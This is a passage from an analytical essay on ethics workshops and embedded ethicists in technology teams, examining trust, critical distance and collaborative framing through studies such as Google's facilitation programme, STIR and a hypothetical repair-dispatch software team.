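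Some teams agreed too quickly. Lange and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including time pressure, dislike of conflict, similar backgrounds and facilitators who didn't look for dissent. Teams that worked well together sometimes had less thorough ethical discussions. But interviews after the workshops suggested that the teams whose members felt most comfortable expressing their views developed the most elaborate ethical frameworks and described them to related teams.

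A team can get on well without being comfortable with disagreement, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Its members may avoid an argument because they value the friendship. Lange and colleagues advise facilitators to invite disagreement explicitly or to ask someone to argue the opposite case. If the repair team agrees within ten minutes that faster dispatch is good for everyone, the facilitator could ask one engineer to make the best case for a tenant who now waits longer.

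Role-play can bring out such views, but some participants dislike it. Senior engineers were the most likely to find it silly, and some junior engineers felt uncomfortable taking on another role at work. Facilitators can explain its purpose and admit that it may feel unfamiliar. One participant embracing a role was usually enough to help the others play along.

Playing a role may also make it safer for a junior person to criticise a project. For example, a designer who plays the tenants' association can criticise the ranking without appearing to criticise her boss. Nobody has tested this in the Google workshops, and it would work only if the boss accepts that she is playing a part.

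### The manager who spoke first

In a workshop about how a team made its decisions, a senior manager took control of the conversation early. He presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions the team had already made and addressed his remarks to the facilitators instead of his colleagues. The junior members said little. When the facilitators set aside time for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat while the others were still thinking.

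The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everyone handed in a written answer before anyone spoke. They asked junior members by name to contribute and gently interrupted the manager when he began to speak for other people. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said earlier.

Written answers probably helped because the junior engineers had to form a view before they heard the manager's. Once he has spoken, anyone who disagrees has to contradict him in public, and some people may adjust their opinion to his without noticing. If the facilitator already has the written answers, he or she can point out where they differ and ask about it, so no junior engineer has to start the disagreement.

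Engineers seem to need to finish their own answers before they see anyone else's. Writing alone isn't enough, since the manager's post in the chat was also written. If the manager can tell who wrote what, a cautious engineer may still write what the manager wants to read, so facilitators could collect the first round anonymously.

The written answers may also explain why inviting people by name worked here but drew short, reluctant replies in other workshops, since someone who has just written down an opinion has something to say. But the facilitators made several changes at once, and people often become more talkative as a day goes on. The account also ends with the workshop, so it can't show whether the junior engineers felt as free to disagree a week later, when the facilitators had gone and the manager was still in charge.

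### When signs of trust are also its results

If Lange and colleagues are right about how trust works, teams that trust a workshop more should engage more and follow through more often. To test this, researchers would have to measure trust separately from engagement and follow-through, which they can't do with the published signs of trust. Lange and colleagues count follow-up action as a sign of alignment, one of the dimensions of trust, but it is also a result that trust should produce. Researchers who use this sign will find that trusting teams follow through, because follow-through helped classify those teams as trusting.

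Engagement has the same problem. Lange and colleagues describe it as partly a matter of voicing concerns, but junior members speaking up is also a sign of inclusivity.

The overlap could easily mislead someone. If the repair team thinks its workshop was a waste of time but the product manager orders the test on 200 pairs of requests anyway, the follow-up would count as a sign of trust that the team doesn't have. The opposite error is also possible. One Google team shelved its objectives after a restructuring made them obsolete, but it may have trusted the workshop completely.

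Lange and colleagues used the five dimensions to sort moments of engagement and resistance, but they did not separately measure how much each person trusted the workshop before the discussion began. This makes it hard to separate trust in the workshop from engagement with it.

Engagement may also lead to trust, since a good discussion can convince people that a workshop is worthwhile. Or a design choice may affect engagement without changing trust. Nothing in the account of the manager's workshop suggests that the junior engineers doubted the facilitators or the content. They seem to have kept quiet because of the manager, and the written exercise gave them a way to contribute despite him.

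Lange and colleagues claim that trust within a team is necessary for responsible innovation, though not sufficient. The product manager's order may be a counterexample, since the test could reveal unfair scores and lead to a fix even if nobody on the team trusted the workshop. Lange and colleagues could reply that a team following orders hasn't genuinely engaged in ethical reasoning. That is reasonable, but if genuine engagement requires trust by definition, no evidence could count against the claim.

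Facilitators can use the five dimensions without settling any of this. When participants stop talking, a facilitator can check the list for possible reasons, such as an unfamiliar scenario or a dominant manager. The circularity becomes a problem when someone uses the same signs as evidence that trust causes teams to act.

### A separate measure of trust

Researchers could start with the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory (METI), which Hendriks and colleagues developed to measure how people judge an expert. Respondents rate the expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives. Six pairs concern expertise (such as "competent–incompetent"), four integrity ("honest–dishonest"), and four benevolence ("considerate–inconsiderate"). Hendriks and colleagues began with 18 pairs and removed four after two surveys, of 237 and 345 people.

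METI measures only what someone thinks of the expert. Hendriks and colleagues distinguish this from actual trust, which a person would show by following the expert's advice or asking for more information. They leave it to later research to find out whether good ratings lead to such behaviour. A study of ethics workshops could keep opinions and behaviour apart in the same way:

1. Before the workshop, researchers ask participants privately about their interest in ethics, their experience of earlier training and their deadlines.
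2. After the facilitators have introduced themselves and the scenario, but before the main discussion, participants rate them in private.
3. Observers who haven't seen the ratings score the discussion from recordings. They might count how many people raise a concern and how often someone examines an objection.
4. Several months later, other researchers check whether the team did what it had promised.

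We can test whether trust matters by checking whether teams with higher early ratings have better discussions and keep more commitments than teams with lower ratings but similar interest and deadlines, as we should expect if it does.

METI would need some changes first. It was designed for laypeople who meet an unfamiliar expert online, while engineers know more than the facilitator about the technical half of the subject. An engineer might consider a facilitator competent in ethics but not in machine learning, so the questionnaire should ask about each separately. Others have already adapted the wording. *Pre-service teachers' perceived value of general pedagogical knowledge for practice* used a version in which student teachers rated authors whose texts they had just read. This is fairly close to the workshop case, because future practitioners were judging people whose ideas they might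 use at work.

The questionnaire also covers only the facilitator, so researchers would have to add statements about the workshop, such as "This scenario could happen with our product" or "My team can act on what we discuss today". They should ask separately whether participants feel able to disagree with their manager, since that concerns psychological safety and may have little to do with the facilitator.

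Participants may not distinguish all five dimensions. Even in METI, ratings of integrity and benevolence were strongly correlated (0.71 in the larger survey), and Altenmüller and colleagues combined them into one scale. Engineers might judge only whether the facilitators know what they are talking about and whether they mean well, which would be close to Baier's distinction.

Ratings alone would not show what causes what, so researchers would also need to vary the workshops. They could randomly assign half of the teams to write answers before speaking and the other half to start with open discussion. If writing led junior members to contribute more but did not change their opinion of the workshop, trust could not explain the improvement. Because members of a team influence one another, the researchers would have to compare whole teams. They would need many teams, and Google's programme took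 about six years to reach 70 workshops.

A high rating also wouldn't show that the facilitators deserved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the person trusted. Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on trust, and that destroying trust can be right. A facilitator who praised the repair team's average waiting time but never mentioned the tenants at the bottom of the list might get excellent marks on all 14 pairs.

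## Staying critical while working closely with a team

Engineers may trust a facilitator who never questions what they are building, so a good facilitator also needs critical distance, which is enough independence from a team's assumptions and interests to question them. This is hard to keep because the things that get engineers to listen can also make a facilitator less independent. A facilitator who learns a team's technical language also picks up its way of dividing up the problem. One who helps the team reach its goals has less reason to ask whether those goals are good, and one who likes the engineers may not want to disappoint them.

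A facilitator who works closely with a team can still be strict about errors, unfair results and missing tests, but risks accepting the team's definition of the problem. Every criticism then makes the product better at something it perhaps shouldn't do.

### A fairer version of the wrong product

Suppose the landlords who use the hypothetical repair team's software ask for a feature that predicts which tenants are likely to complain to the housing regulator if a repair is late. The software will move those tenants up the list and let the others wait. The landlords call this "managing escalation risk", and the team adopts that description of the problem.

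The facilitator understands this kind of model and soon finds that this one predicts poorly for tenants who write in halting English. Of every 100 such tenants who have serious leaks but would never complain to anyone, the model wrongly expects 30 to complain, so those 30 get prompt repairs. At the facilitator's suggestion, the engineers collect better data and retrain the model. It now makes this mistake for only 12 of the 100 and is about as accurate for these tenants as for fluent writers.

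The team has made an improvement by its own standards, but 18 more families are now waiting with water coming through the ceiling because the model no longer makes the mistakes that had protected them. The facilitator was right about the unequal accuracy but missed the main objection, which is that a family shouldn't have to live with a leak for longer because it is unlikely to complain.

One way to notice this kind of objection is to ask what would happen if the product worked perfectly. A perfect version of the new feature would find every tenant who will put up with a leak. More testing can't fix a product that does more harm the better it works. The question won't expose every bad purpose, because a team may imagine the perfect product only from the landlord's point of view.

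### Two traps in Google's workshops

Lange and colleagues describe two ways facilitators can lose their critical distance. They call the first the "credibility-connection trap". Facilitators with strong technical backgrounds gain credibility with engineers, but their fluency may lead them to accept the engineers' view of the problem. Facilitators who challenge that view can raise important ethical questions, but may lose credibility. One facilitator described the way to handle this as "earning the right to push back".

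The second trap is letting ethics work serve only the company's existing aims. Facilitators often win over a team by connecting ethics to its objectives. But if they justify ethics mainly as good for the product, participants may see it as a service to management and not as their own responsibility. The facilitators also lose their grounds for challenging the product's direction. In the repair example, an argument from product quality would favour building the new feature, because the landlords want it and will pay for it, and the tenants it harms are the least likely to make trouble.

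A facilitator in the first trap no longer notices that the purpose is questionable. One in the second may notice, but has to explain why the team shouldn't build the product after telling the product manager that ethics will help it succeed.

Google's facilitators also worked for the same company as the teams. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them accountable in a different way from independent academics. A facilitator who persuades a team to abandon a profitable feature may have to justify this to managers who control the facilitator's budget. Voluntary participation could add to the pressure, because the programme depends on teams asking for workshops, and product managers may not invite someone known for ending products.

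Most of the evidence for both traps comes from the facilitators' own accounts. These probably understate the first trap, since someone who has absorbed a team's assumptions will struggle to notice it. None of the five episodes that Lange and colleagues describe in detail ends with a team dropping a product or changing its purpose. They chose those episodes to illustrate particular failures, so this may have happened in other episodes, but how far the workshops could challenge a team remains unclear.

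### The roles that scientists give to outsiders

Social scientists who work with biologists have faced the same difficulty for longer. In *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016) draw on more than 48 combined years of working with scientists and engineers in synthetic biology, which designs new biological parts and organisms. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues, and is the usual name for programmes in which funders pay social scientists and ethicists to study a technology's effects alongside the technical research.

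In an earlier paper (2015), Balmer and colleagues described the roles social scientists found themselves in. One was the "foreteller", who predicts what might go wrong because a funder requires it. Others were the critic, the representative of the public, and the "social lubricant", who smooths relations within a project. The social scientists wanted to become co-producers of knowledge, with real influence on the research, but found this difficult.

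An organisation can accommodate most of these roles without changing its plans. If the repair team treats its facilitator as a foreteller, the engineers may listen to a prediction about neglected tenants, record it as a risk and carry on. If they expect a critic, they can discount any objection as what a critic would say. A facilitator who smooths relations may help the lead engineer and the designer end an argument about tenants that they needed to have.

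Balmer and colleagues suggest five rules of thumb for avoiding this:

1. Work out the form of the collaboration together. Scientists should commit time and money to it before a funder awards the grant, and social scientists should usually refuse last-minute invitations.
2. Take risks, for example by presenting findings through art or design when academic writing doesn't reach scientists. Funders and universities should protect the people who take these risks.
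3. Reflect together on the collaboration itself, including whose contributions count and who is vulnerable.
4. Talk openly about goals that the partners don't share.
5. Be neighbourly, which means staying close and treating conflict as part of working together.

The last two rules are the most relevant to keeping a critical distance. Balmer and colleagues say that working near scientists doesn't oblige anyone to "get on board" with a project's aims or be more positive about it. Like a neighbour who objects to what you are building next door, a collaborator can disagree with the scientists and keep working near them. Balmer and colleagues also think that people should leave a collaboration that isn't working, however much effort they have put into it.

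The rules draw only on social scientists' experience, and natural scientists might remember the same collaborations differently. Nobody has compared projects that followed the rules with projects that didn't. Balmer and colleagues also admit that good relations can't overcome how universities, funders and governments distribute power. Junior researchers are the most vulnerable, especially when a natural scientist controls the grant that pays them. An ethics facilitator on a company's payroll may be in a similar position.

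### Whose values and whose skills

A facilitator can combine outside contributions with what the team already has. Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping the Integrative Field*, sort collaborations between technical experts and outsiders into four modes, based on two choices. The outsider can serve the experts' existing values or introduce new ones, and can develop the experts' existing skills or supply additional ones.

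| Mode | Values | Skills | With the repair team's new feature | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | The team's | The team's | Help the engineers and the designer to agree what "escalation risk" means | The team co-opts the work |
| Augment | The team's | The outsider's | Supply a test of accuracy for halting English | Engineers leave ethics to the outsider |
| Problematise | New | The team's | Ask why a quiet tenant should wait longer, and let the team work out an answer | The team resists |
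| Reform | New | The outsider's | Bring in a housing specialist to rank repairs by danger to health | The team ejects the outsider |

Each mode has a real example. The Toolbox Project facilitates by holding structured workshops where researchers from different disciplines explain their assumptions to one another. Value Sensitive Design augments a design process with methods for identifying the people a technology affects and the values at stake. STIR problematises researchers' decisions by asking them about those decisions. Human Practices tries to reform synthetic biology by having anthropologists and ethicists define problems jointly with biologists.

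In the repair example, the facilitator worked entirely in the second row, supplying a skill the team lacked in order to serve a goal it already had. This is useful when the goal is sound, but only the last two rows bring in a value that someone could use to object to the goal. Fisher and colleagues expect reform to be the hardest mode to carry out and facilitation the easiest, because reform requires experts to learn the most and doesn't connect that learning to anything they already care about.

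Lange and colleagues place Google's workshops mainly in the problematising mode, since they introduce new values but rely on engineers' own capacity to imagine and deliberate. The workshops also augment when they teach unfamiliar ethical concepts. A workshop may change modes during the day. The facilitators can begin by questioning a product's purpose, meet resistance and retreat to improving the product, and everyone may still feel that the session went well.

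Fisher and colleagues recommend offsetting a weakness of one mode by borrowing from the opposite mode. A facilitator who unsettles the repair team by asking about quiet tenants could also offer something practical, such as a published scale for judging hazards in the home, to give the engineers a way to work on the question. A facilitator who supplies a fairness test could ask the engineers to decide what result would be unacceptable, which makes it harder for them to leave the ethics to the facilitator.

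The scheme is a way of thinking about these choices and doesn't measure their results. Fisher and colleagues call their own placement of the four programmes imperfect, and they predict how each mode fails by reasoning about it rather than by counting failures.

### What closeness can change

Someone who works beside a team can influence a decision while people are still making it, which a reviewer who arrives after the experiments cannot do. In a laboratory study described by Gorman and colleagues, Erik Fisher, who leads STIR, asked a researcher how they made decisions. His questions prompted the researcher to consider alternatives and replace a key compound with a related one that nobody in the laboratory had tried. The new compound gave a higher yield and a cleaner process that fouled the instruments less.

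Their other example is the materials science student Gorman helped supervise. The student's other supervisor, Groves, suggested starting from major global problems and looking for a project small enough for a master's degree. They settled on materials that might eventually help researchers study blood flow and heart disease. Groves later told Gorman that the social goal had improved the science, because without it he would have given up on such a difficult problem. The work led to a patent application.

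In both cases, the outsider's contribution also helped the scientists achieve their own goals. The examples show that an outsider who works closely with a team can influence its research, but not that an outsider could persuade a laboratory to give up something it wanted. Gorman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would happen. They compare these collaborations to trading zones, where people from different cultures exchange things that each side wants. Laboratory members have to see some benefit in giving an outsider their time, and an outsider who mostly brings reasons to stop may eventually have nothing left to offer them.

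A collaboration can also be popular without changing the important decisions. *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (van Oudheusden, 2014) examines NanoSoc, a project that began in Flanders in 2006. The social scientists who ran it brought together citizens, stakeholders and researchers from two nanotechnology institutes because they wanted the institutes to consider society's needs when planning their research.

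The organisers assumed that participants would cooperate, and had no plan for clashes of interest. Some participants thought the public mainly needed educating about science, while the organisers wanted scientists to learn from the public as well. The organisers responded to such differences by appealing for more collaboration, which didn't work. According to van Oudheusden, the project had no tangible effect on strategic decisions at either institute, although some scientists remained enthusiastic after it ended. Nobody carried out a formal follow-up study, but the organisers regarded the lack of influence as a shortcoming.

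Enthusiasm is therefore a poor sign that a collaboration has any power. Van Oudheusden faults the organisers for ignoring power, not for being too close to the scientists. Lange and colleagues take the worry further, noting that facilitators build trust partly by aligning ethics with a team's goals. If people read this as an endorsement of those goals, the trust helps to legitimise them. A company could then cite a workshop as evidence that it had considered the ethics of a decision it had already made. In one Google workshop, a senior manager did something similar by presenting ethical considerations as justifications for past decisions.

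### What distance protects and loses

Fisher and colleagues say the main criticism of collaborative work is that it loses critical distance. They cite Valve and McNally, who suggest that social scientists give their loyalty to the future the experts have in mind in exchange for collaboration. A distant critic owes no such loyalty and can ask whether a project should exist at all without risking a place in the team's meetings.

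But the team may never hear the question. When academics repeatedly criticised one large technology company for racial bias, a director there still saw no need to consult its fairness team. Distance also makes it harder to know what to criticise. An outsider might see that the repair software ranks tenants, but not that a new feature ranks them by their willingness to complain.

Sorenson (2019), in *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, argues that ethnographers should provoke engineers into examining their decisions. She spent five months among engineers on a Danish industrial robotics project. They divided work by technical discipline, and nobody's discipline covered ethics. One robotics engineer said ethics was "not relevant" to industrial robots and treated safety regulations as the test of an ethical design.

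After Sorenson told the engineers stories about the ethical consequences of introducing robots, they could identify ethical issues in their own projects. They still said that the issues weren't their responsibility, or that the design plan, their superiors or the customer left them no choice. Her position outside the usual division of labour helped her raise the subject, but it gave her no influence over the plan. Her fieldwork was mainly descriptive, so it doesn't test whether sustained provocation would change a design.

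### Embedded ethics and independence

In AI and medical technology, some researchers have firmly chosen to work closely with developers. *Embedded ethics* proposes integrating ethics into the whole development of medical AI, with ethicists and developers regularly exchanging views and addressing problems as they arise. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes ethicists and social scientists who attend a healthcare AI team's regular meetings and, where possible, work in the same place. They learn the technical details and normal procedures, and can raise a concern before it becomes an afterthought. According to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, having an ethicist or ethics team on board has become the ideal standard. The Center for Neurotechnology, for example, included a dedicated ethics team in its research for ten years.

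Embedded ethics can limit an ethicist's critical distance. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* observes that the approach starts from the engineering process, so the ethicist works on the problems that arise there. Suppose a clinic wants software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can double-book those slots. During development, an embedded ethicist might well discover that the predictions are worse for some groups of patients. The engineering process is less likely to prompt the ethicist to ask whether the clinic should instead offer transport to patients who are likely to miss appointments.

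Embedded researchers are supposed to move back and forth between the team's problems and established debates in ethics and social science. Those debates give them a standard that the team didn't write, which can help them avoid simply adopting the team's views. This works only if they remain free to criticize the team by that standard. Sharing an office and knowing the software in detail don't take away that freedom, but researchers might lose it if the project leader can decline to renew their contract.

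An ethicist can therefore work beside engineers every day and still answer to somebody else. Fisher and colleagues classify STIR's researchers as embedded in the laboratory but independent of it for funding or accountability. They treat the Toolbox Project as dependent on the experts, even though it meets them in separate workshops. For a company's ethicist, independence depends partly on who pays and assesses them, whether they may publish, and whether they can refuse a project. Independent funding makes it easier to disagree with a team, though an ethicist who has it may still come to share the team's assumptions.

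### Four practical arrangements

Facilitators and companies can try to keep both access and independence in several ways, each with its own price.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Earn credibility before pushing back | The team's willingness to listen | Early decisions go unchallenged, and the facilitator may come to share the team's view |
| State disagreements over goals at intake | Honesty about what the facilitator wants | The team may withdraw |
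| Pair an insider with an outsider | Technical accuracy and an independent view | More time, and access to confidential information |
| Separate facilitators from reviewers | The team's candour | The facilitator can't stop a harmful product |

Earning credibility first suits long collaborations better than short ones. Shannon Conley, the political scientist who learned to copy DNA in a genetics laboratory, led her discussion of responsible innovation near the end of a three-month stay. A facilitator running a one-day workshop doesn't have time to wait. Waiting also gives a facilitator longer to get used to the team's assumptions. A facilitator could guard against this by writing down any doubts about the product's purpose before the first technical briefing and rereading them before the workshop. Some doubts will turn out to be misunderstandings, but if others have faded without being answered,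 the facilitator may have stopped seeing the problem.

The facilitator can raise any remaining doubts at intake. At Google, if the facilitators and participants wanted different things, this could undermine engagement for the whole workshop when it stayed hidden, but was manageable if it came out beforehand. With the repair team, the facilitator might offer to test the predictions if the team also discusses whether quiet tenants should wait longer. Van Oudheusden would go further and let all the participants discuss the terms at the start. He also suggests asking them before, during and after a collaboration what is at stake for them, which could reveal interests that the product manager doesn't mention at intake.

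Balmer and colleagues argue that frankness is usually worth the risk of losing the relationship, and that concealment becomes an unbearable emotional burden over the years. They are replying to Fitzgerald and others, who argue that some collaborations work better if people conceal part of what they want. Balmer and colleagues' argument is weaker for a two-day workshop, where nobody has to keep up the pretence for long. But concealment is still a bad idea there, because some engineers already suspect facilitators of having a hidden agenda, and discovering one would confirm their suspicion.

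If the product manager refuses to discuss the purpose, the facilitator can decline to run the workshop. Declining avoids lending approval to the feature, but it also means no one examines how accurate the feature is for tenants who write in halting English. The choice depends on how serious the objection is. Helping to improve a product with a doubtful purpose may be reasonable if the improvement protects people in the meantime, but in the repair example it made things worse.

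Google's co-facilitation combined technical and ethical skills, but both people came from the company. Pairing an insider with an outsider would bring in the second person from elsewhere, such as a university or a tenants' association. Something like this partnership developed in Conley's laboratory, where she taught a postdoctoral researcher some basic sociology. He became more aware of how the laboratory might look from outside and tried to influence how his colleagues saw it. An insider can question how the group sees itself without seeming to attack it, while an outsider is less likely to take its habits for granted.

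In a company, the insider could check the technical facts and find out who has the power to change the plan. The outsider could be responsible for questioning the product's purpose and send an opinion to someone above the team. Lawyers may require a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent the outsider from objecting publicly. The engineers might also listen to the insider and treat the outsider as the official critic, one of the roles Balmer and colleagues hoped to escape. To avoid this, the pair could take turns raising objections. Nobody seems to have tested whether such pairs question a product's purpose more often than two employees do.

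Separating facilitators from reviewers protects candour only if facilitators say at the start which admissions they couldn't keep private, such as one that reveals an immediate danger to someone's life. Otherwise, they will have to choose between breaking a confidence and hiding a danger the first time someone makes a serious admission.

The separation also means that someone else must have the power to act on an objection. Lange and colleagues accept that no workshop can settle a structural conflict between a company's commercial interests and social values, which requires other forms of governance. The repair team's facilitator can get the engineers to see that their feature penalises tenants who don't complain, but the landlords asked for the feature and the company wants their business. If the reviewers check only accuracy, privacy and security, they will probably approve the retrained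 model.

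## Whether presenting challenge as shared inquiry changes how it is received

A facilitator who sees a fault in a team's product has to raise it in a way the team will consider. The usual advice is to use collaborative framing, which means presenting a challenge to the team's assumptions as a question to investigate together rather than as a verdict on the team. This advice assumes that the framing itself makes a team less defensive and more willing to revise its decision, even when the challenge is the same.

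How engineers receive a challenge doesn't have to match what they do about it. They may listen politely and change nothing, or argue for an hour and then fix the problem.

### One challenge, three wordings

Suppose a facilitator has tried the hypothetical repair team's model on 20 of the 200 pairs, each containing the same request in fluent and in halting English. In 14 pairs, the model ranked the halting version lower. The facilitator wants the team to postpone its pilot until it has tested all 200 pairs and closed the gap.

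| Wording | What the facilitator tells the team |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "In 14 of 20 pairs, your model ranked the halting version lower. You trained it on old dispatch records and never checked them for this. The pilot shouldn't start until you have tested all 200 pairs and closed the gap." |
| Shared inquiry | "In 14 of 20 pairs, the model ranked the halting version lower. The old dispatch records could be the reason, but you know them better than I do. What else might explain it? The pilot shouldn't start until we have tested all 200 pairs and closed the gap." |
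| Softened | "It might be interesting to think about how the model copes with different styles of writing." |

In the shared inquiry, the facilitator presents the same evidence and makes the same demand as in the verdict, but doesn't blame the team and lets the engineers look for another explanation. The softened version leaves out the evidence and the demand, so the team has little to object to and will probably take it well. A facilitator who switches from the verdict to the softened version may think that better framing has won the engineers over, when in fact they are no longer being challenged.

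Shared inquiry might plausibly work better than a verdict because an engineer who agrees with the verdict admits, in front of colleagues and perhaps a manager, to having been careless. When the concern is raised as a shared question, the engineer can suggest a cause and propose a fix without that admission.

Presenting a challenge as shared inquiry may also fail to help. Engineers criticise one another's designs all the time, and some may prefer a plain statement to a question whose answer the facilitator seems to know already. If engineers offer a good explanation and the facilitator brushes it aside, they will conclude that the facilitator had already decided. Shared inquiry therefore requires the facilitator to reconsider if, for example, an engineer shows that the 14 halting requests also left out how much water was leaking.

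Some ethical questions already have clear answers. When the team built a feature that made families wait longer because they were unlikely to complain, it clearly disadvantaged those families. A facilitator who presented this as uncertain would be understating the problem. The team could still work out together what to do about it.

### Benevolent challenge at Google

Lange and colleagues list "challenge perceived as attack" among the ways a workshop can fail. When Google's facilitators pressed participants to examine an assumption, some took it as personal criticism. They became defensive or unsure whether they had understood the workshop, and stopped contributing.

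The programme responded with a principle it calls benevolent challenge. Facilitators still push people beyond what is comfortable, but present the challenge as something to explore together. They admit the limits of their own knowledge, acknowledge the team's constraints and invite participants to challenge them in return. With the repair team, a facilitator might concede that 20 pairs is a small sample and that a delay will annoy the landlord, then ask the engineers to look for faults in how the pairs were written.

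The change in training did not remove the problem, which Lange and colleagues describe as still among the most delicate failures to deal with. They don't report how often participants felt attacked before and after the change, so it's unclear whether, or how much, it helped.

Their best example of reframing is the workshop with the infrastructure team, where an engineer said that "ethics is subjective". The facilitators paused the session to explain that the workshop was not punitive and that the participants would set its direction. They also presented the scenario as a chance for the team to examine its own design choices. Participants who had been guarded joined more readily in the exercises that followed.

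Lange and colleagues conclude that explicit framing can reduce resistance that people bring from earlier experiences. That is reasonable, but other explanations fit equally well. No comparable team did the same workshop without the pause, and people often relax once an introduction ends and they start doing something. The facilitators also judged the change in mood themselves.

The explanation also gave the engineers new information. Someone who fears punishment has less reason to be guarded after learning that none will follow, whatever words the facilitator chooses. A reviewer who can stop a launch couldn't truthfully offer the same reassurance, so the episode doesn't show that reviewers would get the same result by using the facilitators' phrases.

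The account also doesn't describe anyone challenging a particular design decision after the pause, or the team revising one. It shows engineers becoming more willing to take part in a workshop, which is a useful first step, but it doesn't show that presenting a challenge as shared inquiry changes how they receive it.

Facilitators in the programme stressed shared inquiry early on to counter the belief that ethics obstructs innovation. Once one participant accepted this framing, others tended to follow. Much of the persuasion may therefore have come from a colleague, and the facilitators' framing may have mattered mainly because it persuaded the first participant.

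### Questions at the laboratory bench

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), which places outside researchers in laboratories, provides evidence from longer contact. Its protocol divides each decision into the opportunity that prompted it, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives and the expected outcomes. The researcher writes an account of the decision and asks the scientist to correct it. This gives them a shared description of the work, and the scientist can notice a neglected alternative without anyone having called the original choice wrong.

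In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) used the protocol with doctoral students in molecular biology at Delft University of Technology and Arizona State University. He worked with four students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. Four others served as controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

He looked for two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, people find better ways to achieve the goals they already have. In second-order learning, they examine those goals and the assumptions behind them.

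The first-order changes were practical. Schuurbiers asked one student, who kept preparing small amounts of a solution, whether a bigger batch would save time. Another student, looking at the diagram he and Schuurbiers had drawn of his research, realised that he was pursuing too many lines of work and had to drop some. A third found a calculation error while thinking back over his experiments. He credited this partly to Schuurbiers's questions and partly to a presentation he was preparing for a work meeting.

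Second-order learning appeared mostly in conversation. One student needed to insert a gene into a micro-organism and could use either a human or a mouse version. He had discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because using human DNA seemed ethically doubtful. Schuurbiers asked why that would matter, since a gene is only a sequence that a laboratory can synthesise. The student replied that he would have fewer objections to a synthetic copy, and they then discussed public concern and different theories of ethics.

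Schuurbiers's question was a real challenge, framed collaboratively, and the student took it well. But the student had already chosen the mouse gene, and the conversation did not change that decision. It did bring out a moral reason that he had kept from his supervisors.

In another discussion, students argued that nobody can predict which research will benefit society, so funders shouldn't demand social relevance. Schuurbiers accepted this for the sake of argument and asked how a funder with limited money should then choose between two projects. The students saw that they needed some standard of relevance after all. Schuurbiers writes that such discussions were valuable more for the reflection itself than for observable changes in practice.

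### A blunt remark about gloves

The clearest change in behaviour in Schuurbiers's study followed a comment that was closer to a verdict than to shared inquiry. Several researchers had worn plastic gloves to keep a harmful chemical off their skin, then opened a cupboard with the gloves still on. The group invited him to present his findings at the last laboratory meeting he attended, and he pointed out that this broke the safety rules. In the heated debate that followed, some members insisted that people should follow the rules, especially the one about lab coats, which nobody ever seemed to wear.

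A few days later, Schuurbiers heard that several members had started wearing their lab coats again. One said they had been meaning to for some time but expected colleagues to find it odd. After the presentation, they saw a colleague in a lab coat and decided to join in, because then there would be two of them.

Schuurbiers's experience counts against a simple version of the claim. He told a group in public that some of its members were breaking the rules. The group argued about it, and several people changed what they did, so the calmness of the meeting would have been a poor measure of its success.

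But it doesn't show that bluntness works better. By then Schuurbiers had spent weeks in the laboratory, and the group had asked to hear his findings. A stranger might have received a colder response to the same remark. The group also already had safety rules, and wearing a coat protected the people who were asked to change. An engineer who has to delay a pilot for the sake of tenants has much less to gain. The colleague who put on a coat first may also have influenced the writer as much as Schuurbiers did.

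The control students don't show whether the collaborative style itself made a difference. Schuurbiers quotes them only from their first interviews and doesn't compare the two groups' answers at the end. Even a full comparison would only have shown how 12 weeks with an embedded researcher differed from no contact. It couldn't have separated the effect of the collaborative style from that of the attention, the extra time for thinking or the relationship. Lee and colleagues put adapted STIR questions to engineers in single interviews and had only modest success, which may mean that much of the effect depends on the relationship.

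Schuurbiers found that students became willing to discuss wider ethical questions after the collaboration had helped them with their own research. But he also describes embedded researchers as guests who depend on their hosts' acceptance. They can't let criticism spoil good relations, and they have no authority to insist in a serious moral disagreement. Collaborative framing may therefore look more successful than it is, because people who rely on it avoid raising challenges that would be poorly received.

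### The same method in a company

Midstream modulation might not work in companies, because they restrict their researchers' decisions more than universities do. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried it at DSM, a science company with more than 22,000 employees. The company assigned them five researchers working on the same project, a microbial process for making a product currently made from petrochemicals. All five could opt out, and none did. Flipse interviewed each before and after a series of ten weekly meetings, and asked about the economic side of each decision as well as the technical and social sides.

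Flipse and colleagues expected awareness to develop in stages. At first, a social factor influences a decision without the researcher noticing. The researcher then becomes aware of it and may eventually use it deliberately. They report that all five people went through these stages.

In the fullest example, the project's lead geneticist had wanted to present a poster at a conference, but the business department refused because it didn't want to reveal the technology. In his meetings with Flipse, he considered his own reasons for presenting, such as benefiting other scientists, alongside the company's reasons for secrecy. He decided to lobby to present at the next conference. By the last interview he had permission to speak, and he explained that the company needed to convince the market that its process was unique and greener than a competing one.

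The decision changed, but the collaborative questions may not have caused the change. Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader. The executives made the decision, and it gave the geneticist what he had wanted from the start.

Flipse and colleagues list the most prominent deliberate step that each of the others took:

- The computer modeller looked for better arguments to convince the team to use a certain research method.
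- The fermentation researcher organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating scientific results.
- The researcher who purified the product set out to gather information, including on sustainability, that would persuade the business side to use a certain machine.
- The quality controller concluded that an independent organisation should check the sustainability calculations, which DSM already arranged.

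Three of the five, counting the geneticist, had found a better way to argue for something they wanted. None of the steps required a researcher to give up a goal or the company to give up revenue. The method may well help people connect social considerations with their work, but these examples provide little evidence of how they would respond to a challenge they disliked.

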